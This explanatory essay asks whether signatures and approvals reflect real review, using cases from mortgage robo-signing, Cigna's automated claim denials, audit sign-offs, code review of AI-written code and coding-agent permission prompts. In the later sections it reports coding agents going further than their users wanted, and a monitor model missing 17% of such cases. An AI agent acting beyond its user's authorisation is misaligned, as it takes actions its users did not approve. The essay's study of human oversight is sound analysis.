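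The best-known robo-signer was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner for free, noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath, according to ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered 'Robo-Signer,' Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*.

*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) describes how Stephan signed affidavits written by outside law firms. The firms filled in the figures, and his staff of 14 printed the affidavits and stamped his name on them. He signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He checked the borrower's name and compared the amounts owed with the company's computer system, but he did not read the other paragraphs. In the affidavit for the Maine case, he swore that a true copy of the loan note was attached, yet he never checked attachments. He conceded that he did not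 know whether anything apart from the figures and due date was true. His staff took the papers to a notary after he had signed them, although the notary was supposed to watch him sign.

Stephan estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit. Even at five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours, but an eight-hour day allows only 72 seconds per document. He may have meant only the most important affidavits, since the 400 also included deeds and other papers. He kept no log, so the estimate is hard to check. His pay did not depend on how much he signed, and he believed he was following company policy.

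ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, collected similar testimony from other companies. A signer at OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and trusted an outside contractor to check the contents. One at Chase had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". One at Wells Fargo checked only the dates.

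At GMAC, Stephan relied on the law firms to get the affidavits right, while the law firms relied on his signature to show a judge that someone at GMAC vouched for the facts.

The testimony shows how the signers worked, but not how many affidavits were false. The banks maintained that they had not wrongly evicted anyone. Most of the borrowers may well have been behind on their payments, and if so, most of the unread affidavits were right about the main point. Confirming this would have meant checking the loan files, because the signatures were no evidence either way.

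The companies paid for it. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC under its new name, Ally, reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states (Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*). The National Association of Realtors (2012) put the relief for homeowners at $20 billion and the payments to governments at $5 billion. *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (Kim, 2012) reported that about 750,000 borrowers were to share $1.5 billion, which is about $2,000 each. The settlement also covered other abuses, so the total doesn't show how much the companies paid for the signatures alone.

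Stephan reportedly kept a job at GMAC in a different unit. ProPublica also reported that the company was still pursuing foreclosures based on mortgage assignments (documents that transfer a loan from one owner to another) he had signed. GMAC argued that a person signing an assignment needs the authority to sign it but doesn't need to know the facts. Lorraine Brown, a manager, did go to prison. She ran a company whose staff forged signatures on mortgage papers, and she received a five-year sentence in 2013.

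Robo-signing continued after the scandal broke. In 2011, Reuters identified at least six known robo-signers who had each recently signed thousands more mortgage assignments.

### Refusing claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to the health insurer Cigna's records, its doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler than a language model. It compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it appropriate, and flags mismatches. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

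Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that processing such a refusal normally costs a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its list of procedures subject to refusal, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than the normal processing cost, so refusing these claims made financial sense only if the doctor's review cost very little.

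Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the refusals, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The letter carried the name of a Cigna medical director who had refused 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, that would have taken her about 40 hours. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. The name on the letter had been of little use to him, and the bill was paid only after a reviewer from outside Cigna overturned the refusal, seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

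Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the refusals came after patients had received the care. Cigna also disputed the 1.2-second figure in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx. It said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before their "review and sign-off".

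Cigna's position has some merit. If 50 claims have the same mismatch and the policy excludes all of them, one decision may be enough for the whole batch. But van Terheyden's claim shows that the list could be wrong about a particular patient. The spreadsheet that ProPublica saw counts refusals but does not show how many were mistakes.

The lawsuit over Cigna's use of PxDx is still at an early stage. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so using PxDx. The judge found that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, if the patients' allegations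 are true, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even have overseen the algorithm.

At that stage the judge had to assume that most of the allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna did anything wrong. He also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, and found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can become a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

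The patients sued the company and named no doctor as a defendant, even though its doctors signed the refusals.

Even Cigna's slower reviews had time targets, including four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to a report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but it may still be too short to read a complicated medical file.

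### Auditors and executives who sign

Accounting offers better evidence on whether signatures usually improve the work behind them, which scandals cannot show. Countries have changed their rules on signatures at known dates, so researchers can compare the accounts from before and after.

Audit firms used to sign their reports on a company's accounts in the firm's name only. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, a British rule requires the partner in charge to sign in her own name as well. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audits seemed to improve after the change. For example, unexplained accruals fell. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are flattering the results. Auditors also expressed reservations about accounts more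 often and charged higher fees.

The United States has a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit on a form that goes into a public database, but the partner does not sign the report. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little sign that this improved audits.

They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group the new rule affects. Suppose the share of companies with questionable accounts falls from 10% to 7% where the rule applies, and from 10% to 8% where it does not. The estimated effect of the rule is one percentage point, rather than the three that a simple before-and-after comparison would give, because the other two would probably have happened anyway.

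The studies may have reached different results because signing a report makes a partner feel more responsible than appearing in a database does. But the British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li compared Britain with other countries to allow for this, but the crisis did not affect every country equally. In both studies, the researchers had to infer audit quality from the accounts because they could not watch the partners work.

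Neither result transfers easily to the insurance employee, because an audit partner directs a team for weeks before she signs, and her firm already knows who she is. The studies measure what happens when such a person becomes publicly identifiable, so they cannot show the effect of adding a signature from someone who took no part in the work.

The certificates that executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are harder to study because almost every listed American company had to start at about the same time, soon after the WorldCom scandal and together with new rules for auditors. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates rose until the act passed in 2002 and then fell. But companies increasingly managed their profits through business decisions instead, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can truthfully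 certify the accounts of a company that cut its research budget to meet a profit target. The accounts may therefore have become more honest while some of the decisions behind them got worse.

In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. If investors had learned anything from the oaths, share prices should have moved. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found almost no reaction, although Hirtle (2006) found that bank shares rose when executives certified the accounts. A bank's loans are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from a bank's oath than from another company's.

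### Approving code that a machine wrote

Software companies keep much better records of approval than mortgage companies did. Before a change goes into a shared program, another developer usually reviews it, and the review tool stores the comments and the rejected versions.

AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported in October 2026. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it themselves. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

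Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five other companies, including SAP and Ericsson. The typical developer estimated spending about three hours a week on code review. Of those surveyed, 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

Suppose a developer reviews six changes in those three hours, spending half an hour on each. With 45 times as much code and the same three hours, she would have 40 seconds for a change of the same size. Even with 30 hours a week for review, she would have less than seven minutes. Anthropic's engineers may well manage differently, for instance by letting AI do much of the checking. But one developer in the survey doubted that a model would notice its own errors, saying "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it." Some developers expected human review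 to continue partly for legal reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits.

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system that runs most servers, requires a "Signed-off-by" line on every change. Under the project's documented rules, AI agents may not add this line, because only a human can legally certify what it means. The human must review the AI's code and take full responsibility for it, and credits the AI in an "Assisted-by" line.

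In a "Signed-off-by" line, the contributor mainly certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. In a separate "Reviewed-by" line, a reviewer states that they carried out a technical review, but expressly does not guarantee that the code works. The separate lines keep a statement about copyright from being mistaken for one about quality, whereas the insurer's single "Approve" button doesn't specify what the person clicking it is confirming.

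AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template for open-source projects, is stricter about contributors' responsibility and focuses less on their tools. Contributors affirm that they wrote and tested everything they submit, and the policy rejects "code you cannot explain line by line". They can use AI privately but must not mention it, on the grounds that disclosure does not make bad work acceptable. Project maintainers can reject a contribution on suspicion alone. Rejecting an employee's work this way would be unfair, but a volunteer project has no duty to accept anyone's code.

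The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour disruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon blamed badly configured permissions rather than AI, but afterward it required review by a colleague for access to live systems. Whether that helps depends on how often the colleague refuses and whether the refusals are right.

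Code review can stop harmful changes. In 2020, Linux maintainers rejected or ignored the flawed changes that university researchers had submitted to test them. In 2021, developers of the programming language PHP found a backdoor in its code during routine review, within hours of its appearance.

McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects and estimated that parts of a program with little participation in review had up to five more defects after release. They measured participation partly by whether anyone had discussed a change before approving it. Parts that get little review may also have more defects for other reasons, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of review. It still suggests that approval is more useful when someone has discussed the change first.

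### Clicking through an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or deleting a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its Claude Code agent approved 93% of these requests. The company worried that people stop paying attention when they approve so many, and introduced a mode in which a second model screens the agent's actions. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the second model missed 17%. Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for people, so it is unclear whether the model reviews actions better than the users it replaces.

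An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that experienced users approve fewer steps. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. That could be better supervision if they watch closely enough to interrupt before the damage is done. But people who trust the agent are more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions, so experience may not have caused the difference.

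### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

An approval rate of 93% sounds like rubber-stamping, but it is consistent with perfect attention. Let *e* be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *c* the share of those that she does refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that she refuses by mistake. Her overall refusal rate is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Each of these users would refuse 7% of requests:

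| User | Requests she ought to refuse (*e*) | Bad requests she refuses (*c*) | Good requests she refuses (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Careless reviewer | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| Someone refusing at random | 1% | 7% | 7% |

A company that knows only the refusal rate cannot tell these users apart. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is more informative, because even a good system makes some mistakes.

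Planted errors help because the company knows which items are bad, so it can measure *c* and *f* separately. A genuine reviewer refuses a far larger share of the bad items than of the good ones, while someone who approves everything, or refuses at random, approves both at about the same rate.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Undercover inspectors also carry test items through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 such undercover tests. The inspectors knew the system's weaknesses and designed their tests around them, so an ordinary smuggler would probably be caught more often. But passengers had no sign of the problem from the screeners' daily records.

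An employer who plants errors to test reviewers can avoid resentment by announcing the tests in advance. In 2021 the Linux project barred contributions from a university whose researchers had tested its maintainers this way without their agreement.

The time spent on a file is mainly useful for showing that no review took place. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but someone who spends ten minutes on it may have been answering email. Edits are also weak evidence of review, since the doctors who corrected a draft's wording left its dangerous advice in place. A more informative measure is how often a reviewer changes the outcome, for instance by paying a claim that the system had flagged for refusal.

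Even a reviewer who often changes outcomes will miss some mistakes, and appeals will uncover few of them if only 5% of patients appeal. An insurer could instead ask independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals. If the doctors overturned 40 out of 400, the true rate of wrong refusals would probably be between 7% and 13%. Out of 300,000 refusals, that would leave 21,000 to 39,000 patients with a bill their insurer should have paid.
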